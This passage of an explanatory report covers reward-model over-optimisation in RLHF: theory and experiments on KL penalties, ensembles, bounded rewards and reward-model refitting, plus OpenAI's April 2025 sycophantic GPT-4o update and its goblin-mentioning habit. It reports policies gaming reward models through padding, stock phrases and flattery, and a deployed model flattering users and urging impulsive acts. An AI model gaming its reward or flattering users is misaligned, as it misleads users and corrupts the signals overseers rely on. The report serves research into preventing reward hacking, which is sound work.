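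Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can roughly reach the limit. If a developer picks about √(2M) answers and compares every pair, the comparisons reveal the full ranking of those answers, and a policy can use it to get within a factor of about 1.4 of the limit when M and K are large. This also holds with noisy labels, because each answer appears in many comparisons and the noise averages out.

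### How well does the law fit?

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model from NVIDIA and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They sampled 600 answers to each of 1,000 real user prompts and paired them, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt and 300,000 in total. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, varying the number of prompts but always using all 300 comparisons for each. They then tested best-of-N on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers to each, and recorded the highest average gold score at any N.

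For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for growth in proportion to √M and 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. This is strong evidence that additional comparisons bring rapidly diminishing returns. The evidence for √log M over log M is much weaker. A curve based on log M explained 99.0% of the variation, and it fitted the smallest proxy slightly better when the labels were noisy. The √log M curve fitted the two larger proxies significantly better when the labels had no noise. But √log M only rises from 2.5 to 3.6 over the whole range of data, and the two curves look much the same over such a short range.

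The results held up when the researchers replaced best-of-N with the exact solution for a KL-penalised policy, approximated by reweighting the same sampled answers. They also held up fairly well when noise changed about a third of the labels, and even though the gold scores didn't follow a bell curve. However, the researchers fitted the height and slope of each curve to the data, so they tested how the peak grows, not whether it reaches the theoretical ceiling. They didn't train any policies, and best-of-N with 8,192 answers reaches only about 8 nats. It is still unknown whether the law holds for PPO or with human labels.

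### Why a KL penalty can fail

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that staying close to the reference policy may offer no protection if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error gets larger. Some policies can then earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence from the reference policy, while their answers are no better than that policy's.

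Suppose a policy copies the reference policy except that, one time in t, it gives an answer that the reward model overestimates by at least t points. This raises the average reward by about 1 point or more, whatever the value of t. The KL divergence between the two policies depends on how rare such answers were under the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives them with probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail. With t = 100, the new policy must raise their frequency from one in a million to one in a hundred, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. With t = 10,000, the divergence is only about 0.002 nats. The same reward gain incurs a smaller KL penalty as the errors get more extreme, so the penalty pushes the policy towards rare but enormous errors. If the errors followed a bell curve instead, an overestimate of 100 standard deviations would be so rare that raising its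 frequency to one in a hundred would give a divergence of about 50 nats.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model roughly followed a bell curve. The researchers also searched for texts with unusually high scores, but the best one they found was so unlikely that using it 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only about 0.03. They couldn't search every possible text, and light-tailed scores don't prove light-tailed errors, but catastrophic failure of this kind seems unlikely for reward models like these. It is a bigger concern for rewards such as trading profits, which are known to have heavy tails.

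If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and unrelated to quality, then in theory weakening the KL penalty makes true quality rise without limit. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, so at least one of those assumptions must be wrong for their reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are related to quality, and give an example of how much this matters. Suppose quality follows a bell curve and the reward model misjudges only answers within one standard deviation of the average, by a random error with a standard deviation of 2. Even though these errors average zero, an answer with a score above 6 is over a million times more likely to be a mediocre answer with a lucky error than an excellent one. Selection, however strict, will hardly ever pick an answer more than one standard deviation above average.

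This seems the best available explanation of the decline, and it fits the known errors of reward models. For example, they give too high a score to answers padded with jargon, which are worse than plain ones, so selecting for this error directly lowers quality.

### Staying close and stopping early

When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty to PPO, the gold score at any given divergence didn't improve. The penalty only made the policy settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much as stopping training sooner would. They warn that this result could depend on their training settings, but it suggests that a KL limit only delays the decline, or avoids it by giving up further optimisation.

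Stopping sooner can help a lot if the policy would otherwise pass the peak. In one experiment in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), raising the KL penalty coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward but made a language-model judge prefer the policy's answers more often. However, a penalty strong enough to remove the decline completely can also limit how good the policy gets. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023), this took a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy ended up considerably worse than it could have been. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) points to one reason. A KL limit also rules out good answers that are far from what the initial policy would write, even if the preference data covers them well.

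A fixed penalty is probably not the best choice. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that weakening the penalty during training gave better results than keeping it constant. Periodically replacing the reference policy with the current policy worked better still, perhaps because this kept the policy near answers that had already turned out well.

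Early stopping has the same limits as a KL penalty, and the developer also has to know when to stop. The proxy reward usually keeps rising, so Baldo and colleagues needed a separate benchmark to see that their story-writing policy had got worse. For methods that choose or reweight answers without further training, *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) similarly uses a small sample of answers with trusted scores to decide how strongly to optimise. A small sample takes little effort to score, but it may well miss a trick that turns up in one answer in 1,000.

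### Ensembles and averaged weights

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answer. If the models make different mistakes, an answer that one of them scores too high will usually get lower scores from the others. Coste and colleagues tested combining five scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. If the scores are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 7, the average is 3, the lowest is 2, and the average minus half the variance is 1. An answer that all five models scored 3 would get 3 from every method, so the last two methods penalise disagreement.

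"Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization" repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with open models and changed 25% of the labels at random. Best-of-N over-optimised against a single reward model, and averaging the scores of five models reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Two more cautious methods took the lowest of the five scores or lowered the average when the models disagreed. With either one, the gold score, which came from a larger reward model standing in for human judgement, didn't fall even with 12,500 samples, and it ended up to about 75% higher than with a single model. PPO was harder to control, and the cautious methods alone only reduced the decline. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single model needed, prevented the decline with no noticeable loss of performance.

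Eisenstein and colleagues got less encouraging results with human labels. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on held-out data. Yet when two of them came from different pretrained models, they disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. Reward models built from the same pretrained model agreed more, including on which answers they overrated, so ensembles were more robust when each member came from a different pretrained model.

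Even the more varied ensembles didn't stop reward hacking. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote overly short summaries, those trained for summary quality wrote overly long ones, and chat policies overused stock formats. Every member of an ensemble rewarded these habits, so combining their scores changed little. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also gives this as the reason ensembles remain an incomplete defence.

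The earlier example helps explain why the two studies differ. Choosing among 16 samples with one reward model gives an average quality of 1.25. Averaging five models with independent errors raises this to 1.61. If half of the error variance is common to all five, the average quality is 1.40, and even an unlimited number of models would reach only 1.44. Coste and colleagues added random label noise, which averaging across models can partly cancel out. Human labels also contain systematic preferences, such as a preference for lists, which every model trained on them can learn. Ensembles can therefore raise the peak by removing independent errors, but they only delay the decline that shared errors cause.

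Running five reward models also takes about five times as much compute as running one. Weight averaging avoids this by averaging the parameters of several reward models to make a single network. The usual method, WARM, requires the models to start from the same pretrained model, which is the less varied kind of ensemble. In Fu and colleagues' test, WARM prevented most of the damage from PPO. But averaging does not remove a fault that all the models share. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), the reward models all scored biased answers higher than unbiased ones. The bias grew under PPO with each of the three robust reward models tested, and it grew fastest with WARM.

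### Bounded rewards

Developers can also limit the reward an answer can receive. Fu and colleagues subtract the score of a reference answer from the score of the policy's answer, then apply the logistic function to the difference. The result is the Bradley-Terry probability that the policy's answer would be preferred to the reference. A lead of 1 point gives a reward of 0.73, a lead of 3 gives 0.95 and a lead of 6 gives 0.998. The policy's reward therefore rises substantially when its answer overtakes the reference, but raising the score much further adds little.

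They compared this method with several others by training a 2-billion-parameter policy for one pass through about 33,000 examples. A language model then judged the trained policy's answers against the initial policy's, with an adjustment for length.

| Method | Win rate against the initial policy |
|---|---|
| PPO with the ordinary reward | 0.1% |
| Separate length and quality heads | 0.0% |
| Clipping to one standard deviation around a running average | 0.0% |
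| Weight averaging (WARM) | 60.7% |
| Rescaling between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Logistic function of the lead over reference answers | 70.8% |

Clipping may have failed because its limits follow the running average, so the upper limit can rise along with the scores. The method with separate heads was meant to remove length bias, but the policy trained with it wrote answers four times as long as the initial policy's.

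These large differences show how well each method avoided collapse by the end of training, not how good the policy was at its best. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method did little to improve the policy at its best. It mainly kept quality high for longer, so exactly when they stopped training mattered less. The reward also levelled off while quality was still high, which gave them a usable signal to stop.

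Bounding the reward probably helps partly by making training more stable. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards, and very large rewards make this harder. In some runs with the ordinary reward, the proxy reward eventually collapsed along with quality, which isn't what happens in over-optimisation. Bounding also helped less with GRPO, which has no critic, and made little difference for one of the four base models, which hadn't collapsed without it.

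Bounding also can't correct a wrong ranking. The logistic function never changes which answer to a prompt scores highest, so best-of-N would choose the same answers with or without it, including the trick that scored 8. In policy training, a bound shrinks the extra reward for the trick, but long enough training could still push the policy towards it.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a KL penalty limits how much more likely training can make any answer. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) shows, for image generation, that the best policy under a penalty β makes no answer more than e^(1/β) times as likely as it was under the reference policy. With β = 0.1 that factor is about 22,000, which would keep a bad answer rare if the reference policy gives it once in a billion times, but not if it gives it once in a thousand. Fu and colleagues used β = 0.005, for which the factor is e^200, so the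 limit had no practical effect in their experiments.

Bounded rewards rule out the failures that heavy tails cause, since no error can then be enormous, but the policy can no longer distinguish very good outcomes from good ones. This matters little for a chatbot that only has to beat a reference answer. Kwa and colleagues give the contrasting example of a trading agent, which would have no reason to avoid a ruinous loss if its reward were the same for all large losses.

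## How is a reward model kept accurate while the policy changes?

To correct a reward model's errors, developers have to update it, usually several times, because each round of policy training changes the answers it scores. KL penalties, ensembles and bounded rewards limit the damage from these errors but don't correct them.

### Why a reward model goes stale

As training changes the policy, its answers become less like the ones the reward model learned from. Researchers call this distribution shift. A reward model that has fallen behind the policy is stale, even though the reward model itself has not changed.

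Collecting more comparisons of the old policy's answers may not keep the reward model accurate, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model that can't reproduce people's judgements exactly will be most accurate on the answers that are common in its training data. Suppose the true quality of an answer x hundred words long is 4x − x²/2, which peaks at 400 words, and the reward model can only represent a straight line. If the old policy's answers are spread evenly around 200 words, the best line rises by 2 points per hundred words, however many answers people judge. The policy therefore learns to write more. For answers spread evenly around 600 words, the best line would fall by 2 points per hundred words, but the old reward model still scores longer answers higher.

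A policy can quickly learn to exploit a fixed reward model. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator against one. Over 1,000 updates, the average reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while a benchmark's motion score for the videos fell from 68 to 28. Their reward model reads the generator's internal representation of an unfinished video, so tiny continuous changes can raise the reward. A language model can only change whole tokens, so it probably takes longer to exploit a reward model.

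### Signs to monitor

The reward itself is a poor warning, because it usually keeps rising.

| Measurement | Warning sign | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons of the new and old policies | The reward rises, but people don't prefer the new answers | Labellers may share the reward model's biases |
| Accuracy on fresh pairs from the current policy | It falls below accuracy on older pairs | The fresh pairs may be harder to judge |
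| Reward on prompts from different sources | It rises on one source and falls on another | The sources may need different kinds of answer |
| Length, lists and emojis | They keep moving in one direction | Some of the change may be an improvement |
| Openings and phrases shared between answers | One phrase spreads to unrelated prompts | A program finds only the patterns it looks for |

As a policy improves, its answers to the same prompt may become closer in quality and so harder for anyone to rank. If two people label each new pair, their rate of agreement shows how much of any drop in the reward model's accuracy is due to this difficulty.

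Accuracy also doesn't measure how much harm the errors do. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* derives the effect of a wrong label in DPO. Let Δ be the policy's log-probability for the better answer minus its log-probability for the worse one, measured relative to the reference policy. A correct label gives a loss of −ln σ(βΔ) and a wrong label gives −ln σ(−βΔ). The wrong label's loss is larger by βΔ, so the error changes the policy's update by β times the gradient of Δ. Because this gradient differs from pair to pair, two reward models with the same accuracy can push the policy in different directions. Errors that all favour one style will add up, while scattered errors would partly cancel. The paper offers the derivation as a possible explanation of its results and doesn't measure the size of the effect.

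*CharacterFlywheel*, Meta's account of 15 versions of the model behind its character chatbots, contains the best documented case from a deployed product. Meta measured how often its reward model scored a new version's answer above the old version's. Version 12 had a win rate of 70.7% on prompts from users, above the 50% to 65% of successful versions, but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testing. In a week-long randomised test, version 12 hardly changed how widely people used the chatbots (+0.05%), and engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The developers could have taken the low internal win rate as a warning before release.

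Meta then set a ceiling of 65% for the win rate and a target of 60%. The next three versions stayed under the ceiling, and engagement grew again. One failure and three successes are not much evidence for an exact number, and engagement is an imperfect measure of whether an answer was good. Still, the reward model also overstated progress in versions that worked. Before the public launch, people preferred each new version to the previous one 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, while the reward model's estimates were 53.6% to 57.6%.

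Meta also measures length and counts emojis and stock phrases such as "I feel like" in preferred and rejected answers, then does the same for the policy's answers after each stage of training. Comparing the preferred and rejected answers can reveal a habit that the labels happen to favour before policy training amplifies it.

### Repeating RLHF with new comparisons

Developers usually collect comparisons of the current policy's answers, refit the reward model and train the policy again, as Meta did for Llama 2. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied the choices this involves in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds, using a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human labellers. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their proxy reward models had 70 million or 160 million. In each round, the gold model labelled pairs of answers to 1,000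 prompts, and the researchers then trained the policy with PPO for 6,000 steps.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at that distance, however the researchers combined the data. Pooling the comparisons from all rounds gave the highest scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats. Training only on the latest comparisons did somewhat worse, as did training on a sample of the same size drawn from all rounds.

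Newer answers and more data both seem to have helped. A fourth-round reward model trained only on the latest comparisons had no more data than the first-round model, so its advantage must have come from the newer answers. Pooling comparisons across rounds gave the reward model four times as much data, which is the most likely reason it did even better.

The researchers also tried combining the reward models from different rounds. With the 70-million-parameter models, averaging their scores or their weights was no better than using the latest model. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score nearly matched pooling the data by the fourth round. With pooling, each refit takes more compute as the data grows, while combining scores requires running every old reward model on every new answer.

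The starting policy also mattered. Restarting each round from the original policy was safest, because habits learned by exploiting one reward model didn't carry over to the next round. When each round continued from the latest policy, the policies over-optimised in the second round and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth, partly because their answers had lost variety. Wolf and colleagues also tried starting from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final policies. Results improved steadily, but runs that had badly over-optimised didn't recover.

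Gains flattened after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after four regardless of the researchers' choices. More rounds might not remove it. Wolf and colleagues call a reward model stable if refitting it to the answers of a policy trained against it would give the same reward model. Repeated refitting provably converges to a stable model if, among other conditions, small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the policy's answers. Policy training generally violates that condition, because with a weak KL penalty even a small change in reward can greatly change which answers the policy gives. A stable reward model could also be wrong, because if labellers like flattery, refitting will keep producing a model that rewards it.

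Some of these findings probably apply better to larger models than others. Each round added only 1,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000, so extra data was bound to help. A team that already has 26 million pairs would gain much less from pooling a few thousand more, and might have to weight the new ones more heavily. The plateau after three rounds could also come earlier or later with other models. The argument against continuing from a badly over-optimised policy seems more general, since a larger policy can also lose variety and keep bad habits from earlier rounds.

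### How often to collect new labels

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, compared schedules at the same number of labels. The policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, and a larger reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human labeller.

In the offline version, all labels were for the initial policy's answers. A periodic version trained a new reward model and policy after every 25,600 labels, and an online version updated both after every 64. The most elaborate version also selected which answers to have labeled. It added 100 small networks to the reward model, each estimating the reward separately. For every prompt, it sampled 16 answers and requested a label for the pair on which these estimates disagreed most.

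This last version needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline training with 200,000. The tenfold saving comes from both fresh answers and well-chosen pairs, although the periodic and online versions, which don't choose pairs, also beat offline training. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but this extrapolates well beyond their data.

Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. These methods change an answer's probability in proportion to a signal, p − ½, where p is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the answer would beat another one. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive constant to this signal. If p is 0.7 for the better answer and the constant is 0.05, the better answer's signal rises from 0.20 to 0.25 and the worse answer's rises from −0.20 to −0.15. Lowering the learning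 rate or going back to an earlier checkpoint gave worse results. The constant may help because making one answer less likely doesn't control which other answers become more likely.

The simulated labels arrived immediately and followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Human labellers are slower and less consistent, so a team relying on them would find it hard to update after every 64 choices. Weekly batches, like those Meta collected for Llama 2, are more realistic.

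### Reweighting old comparisons

Ackermann and colleagues try to avoid buying new labels altogether. Their method refits the reward model to the old comparisons, but gives more weight to pairs that the current policy would be more likely to write. For answers A and B to a prompt x, the weight is

w = π(A | x) · π(B | x) / (π_old(A | x) · π_old(B | x))

where π is the current policy and π_old is the one that wrote the answers. If the current policy is three times as likely to write A and half as likely to write B, the pair's loss counts 1.5 times. With enough data, the weighted average loss over old pairs equals the ordinary average loss over pairs from the current policy.

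These weights can become very large. If the current policy gives every token of a 100-token answer a probability 5% higher than before, the whole answer becomes about 130 times as likely, and a pair of such answers gets a weight of about 17,000. A few pairs can then dominate the fit. Ackermann and colleagues' bound on the error grows in proportion to the largest weight, so doubling that weight requires roughly four times as much data to keep the bound the same. In their language-model experiments, they raised the weights to the power of 0.001, which turns 17,000 into 1.01, and limited them further with a second adjustment.

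Researchers in one study refitted the reward model after every 100,000 training samples and made the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. On a summarisation task, a gold reward model preferred the trained policy's summaries to reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for ordinary PPO, averaged over three runs with a policy of about a billion parameters. The gain was smaller on a chat task with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, from 66.1% to 69.5%.

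The weights may explain only a small part of this. In a separate set of single runs, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Changing the KL reference while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. Refitting the reward model once gave 68.6%, and refitting it twice gave 71.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from changing the reference policy, as one might expect when the weights are so close to equal.

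The method also requires the old policy's probability for every answer in the data. A team that trains on its own policy's answers can record these probabilities, but a public dataset such as HelpSteer3 mixes answers from 17 models. Reweighting also adds no information about an exploit that appears in none of the old pairs.

### Penalising exploits as they appear

Baldo and colleagues, whose story-writing policy became fixated on the word "galactic", keep the reward model fixed and correct its scores during training. In their method, Dynalize, published in October 2026, a large language model looks for undesirable habits that the reward model overpays, and a smaller one checks every answer for them. The reward at training step t is

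r_t(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − λ · (number of active penalties that answer y triggers)

where r_RM is the reward model's score and λ is 0.5. Suppose a reply scores 1.4 but triggers two penalties, while another scores 0.9 and triggers none. The first reply's reward falls to 0.4, so training favours the second.

Every five steps, the larger model reads 32 recent answers, two for each of 16 prompts, with their scores. It looks for faults in answers that scored above average for their prompt, since training already discourages lower-scoring ones. It can add at most one penalty at a time, and only if the fault appears in answers to at least two prompts. Another check rejects penalties that overlap with existing ones. Penalties are removed when sampled answers no longer trigger them. Policy training continues throughout, though checking every answer takes extra compute.

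Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter policy for 200 steps each on counselling and short-story writing. They evaluated the counselling with MindEval, which scores simulated conversations from 1 to 6, and the stories with a creative-writing benchmark that runs from 0 to 100.

| Task and method | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
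| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Creative writing, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Dynalize's quality peaked higher and then fell less, though it still fell somewhat in both tasks. Dynalize ended with lower reward-model scores, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have picked the worse policy.

Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With Dynalize, "Okay" spread just as fast until the method penalised it, because Dynalize can only react to habits that have already appeared. By the end of training, more than 90% of the unpenalised counselling policy's replies showed at least one of the 20 faults Dynalize had found, with an average of more than four per reply. Dynalize reduced that average to fewer than two. Training on conversations of up to four replies,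 where the reward model could see earlier repetitions, didn't prevent the decline.

These results depend heavily on the judgement of language models. The model that proposed the penalties also scored the benchmarks. Two other models confirmed the advantage in counselling, but the researchers report no human evaluation of the trained policies. Some penalties are also debatable. One lowers the reward when a counsellor introduces an observation with a disclaimer such as "tell me if this misses the mark", partly because the disclaimer makes the reply less confident. Reward models already tend to score justified uncertainty too low, and this penalty could make that worse. The proposing model replaces some of the reward model's biases with its own, although people can at least read and delete its penalties.

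### Why retraining on known exploits wasn't enough

Baldo and colleagues also tested whether the list of faults could repair the counselling reward model. From answers generated during training, they built about 15,000 new pairs, each containing two answers to the same prompt. The preferred answer triggered no penalties and had a high score from the original reward model, and the rejected answer triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 or so examples and trained a new reward model.

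Retraining barely changed the reward model's accuracy on test comparisons, which went from 78.48% to 78.61%. When a policy was trained against the retrained model, MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward kept rising. The faults were mostly new. Adding Dynalize to the retrained model again gave better results than using the reward model alone.

This is good evidence that correcting a list of known exploits doesn't make a reward model safe to optimise against for long. It is weaker evidence against retraining in general, because the researchers retrained only once, and a reward model and a language model chose the new labels. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the simulated labeller judged each new pair. Clinicians comparing the later policy's replies might have penalised faults that nobody had thought to list.

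### Updating both models together

Several newer methods refit the reward model continuously during policy training. They differ most in what keeps the reward model honest.

For tasks with checkable answers, a program can supply the labels. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) refits its reward model to the policy's latest attempts, labelled as correct or incorrect. Easy prompts would otherwise fill the data with correct attempts, so the method weights each attempt by how unusual its outcome is. If the policy solves a problem 90% of the time, each correct attempt gets a weight of 0.1 and each failure 0.9.

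Other methods rely on human feedback for part of the data. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the model being trained is itself a generative reward model, and a second model scores its written critiques. At each step, the researchers update the second model on the examples that have human feedback, so that it fits the current critiques, then use it to score critiques for the remaining examples.

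*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a method that needs no new labels. It uses the reward model to score a group of the policy's latest answers, drops the ambiguous ones, divides the rest into positive and negative examples, and trains the reward model further on them. This can sharpen distinctions the reward model already makes correctly. But if the reward model scores replies that begin with "Okay" too highly, those replies will tend to enter the positive group, and the update may strengthen the error.

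Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that policies and evaluators trained together often develop the same blind spots. The usual signs of a stale reward model then disappear. The model has been trained on many of the policy's recent answers, its predictions match its labels, and the reward is steady, so only a judgement from outside the training loop can reveal the error.

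Su and colleagues' video experiments show that updating a reward model can fail without an adequate reference. When they refitted the reward model continuously but trained the generator towards a fixed score, the measure of motion fell from 84 to 17 between updates 350 and 450. A lower learning rate only delayed the collapse. Their full method uses real videos as a reference, some that people would prefer and some that they would not. The reward model has to rank the preferred videos above the other real videos and the generated ones, and the generator has to match the preferred videos' scores and internal features. After 600 updates, the measure of motion was 87, compared with 68 for the original generator, although image quality was somewhat lower.

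Language models have no exact equivalent of a real video. Human-written answers could serve a similar purpose, but a good policy may write better answers than the people who supplied them. New human comparisons are therefore probably the best way to keep a reward model accurate on open-ended text, even though they are slow to collect and contain labellers' mistakes.

### What maintenance requires

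Published accounts describe parts of a maintenance routine, but no developer appears to have published a complete one. At a minimum, a team needs to be able to trace every reward to the reward model that produced it, and every reward model to its base model, settings and comparisons. For each comparison, the team should record which policy generated the answers and the probability it assigned to each. Without that information, the team can't measure how far the policy has moved or use Ackermann and colleagues' correction.

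Settings that worked with one reward model can stop working with its replacement, because the new model's scores may have a different zero point or spread. Amazon's length penalty, which applies only to positive scores, could affect many more answers. Dynalize's fixed deduction of 0.5 and the minimum score that Meta uses to select training examples for its characters have the same problem. Wolf and colleagues rescale each reward model's scores to an average of zero and a variance of one before comparing them. Developers could do this on a fixed set of answers each time they replace a reward model.

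A reward model could have regression tests, the fixed checks that software teams run on every new version. These could include human comparisons from earlier rounds and pairs of answers that differ only in a known exploit. Meta did something similar for Llama 2 by setting aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch. Fixed tests can show that an old error has returned but can't reveal a new one. Meta therefore also refreshes the prompts it uses to evaluate its characters, and keeps them separate from the training prompts.

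Fresh human checks needn't be very large. With 1,000 pairs from the current policy, a team can measure an accuracy of about 75% to within 2.7 percentage points. This would cost $1,300 at the $1.30 a pair that Banerjee and colleagues used, or several times more with specialists. A random sample of that size can still miss rare exploits, so it makes sense to check extra answers with unusually high scores. Repeating some old comparisons, as Stiennon and colleagues did, would help show whether the labellers' standards had changed rather than the reward model's accuracy.

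There also seems to be no published rule for retiring a reward model. Meta's 65% ceiling is the closest, but it only limits how far a policy may go in one step. A reasonable rule would be to stop training against a reward model when its scores predict people's choices between current answers no better than a crude measure such as length. Another would be to stop when the reward has risen for a set number of steps without any improvement in human comparisons. The team should choose the thresholds before training starts, so that a promising score doesn't influence the choice.

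Developers can keep a reward model's comparisons after retiring the model, since older comparisons were still useful in Wolf and colleagues' pooled data. They can also use the old model as a second check on policies trained against its successor, provided the two models don't make the same errors.

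## What happened when faulty reward signals reached deployed products?

OpenAI has published accounts of two cases in which a faulty reward changed how ChatGPT behaved for its users. An April 2025 update caused GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, to flatter users and agree with them too readily. From late 2025, several newer models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. This habit did much less harm, but OpenAI traced it in more detail and found that it had spread well beyond the setting in which it was rewarded.

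### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated GPT-4o. Staff tested many small training changes separately, combined them into one model and evaluated that model for release. Training ended with reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals, so the model's behaviour depended on both the signals and their weights.

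OpenAI's April update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers, as several public reward models also do.

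A hypothetical example shows how two changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.4 points above a flattering one. A new signal, with 40% of the main signal's weight, scores the flattering answer 0.6 points higher. The candid answer still leads by 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.16. If a second change has the same effect, the flattering answer leads by 0.08, a problem that testing either change alone would not have revealed.

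OpenAI hasn't published the real weights or said what kind of model supplied the main signal. It also hasn't explained how it turned thumbs-up ratings, which each judge a single answer instead of comparing two, into a reward.

The updated model complimented users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential.

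### Why the release tests missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. Its safety evaluations focused on harm that a malicious user might cause. In A/B tests, a small share of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some experts who tested it by hand said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could confirm their impression. It released the update because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

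The A/B test was a weak check on this reward because it measured thumbs ratings, which OpenAI had just used to train the model, along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A good result therefore showed partly that training had worked as designed, and it couldn't show whether users were rewarding the right behavior.

OpenAI says that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a somewhat different account in *The New York Times*, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. Three employees told them that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy before the release. The accounts could both be true if the discussion never became a formal objection. Either way, people had warned OpenAI about the model, and the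 company released it because its metrics looked better.

### The rollback and the new release rules

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and that night staff changed the system prompt (the hidden instructions placed before each conversation) to reduce the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

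Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the previous version was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI returned to it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. A comparison with the previous version would therefore have understated how sycophantic the model had become.

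The *Times* also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalised and three who died. These cases can't be attributed to the April update, which was in full use for only a few days. It is much harder to say how much the reward signals behind earlier versions contributed.

In OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first and shorter explanation, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. The later account contains more specific changes to the release process:

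- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even when A/B tests look good.
- Sycophancy evaluations become part of the release process.
- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give feedback.
- Release notes describe known limitations, including those of small updates.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophancy in early tests on real traffic was 69% lower for free users and 75% lower for paying users than with the most recent GPT-4o. OpenAI made these measurements itself and called them preliminary.

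### How a reward for nerdy writing produced goblins

ChatGPT users could choose among several personalities, including one called Nerdy. In its system prompt, OpenAI asked the model to be a playful and wise mentor, and it used a separate reward signal to train the model to write that way. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains how this signal came to favour mentions of goblins.

The first evidence appeared in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked OpenAI to include them in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but both words were still rare enough that nobody was alarmed.

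The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, a few months later, and a second investigation found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The system prompt asked for playful language, which explained some of this, but not why goblins became more common from one model to the next.

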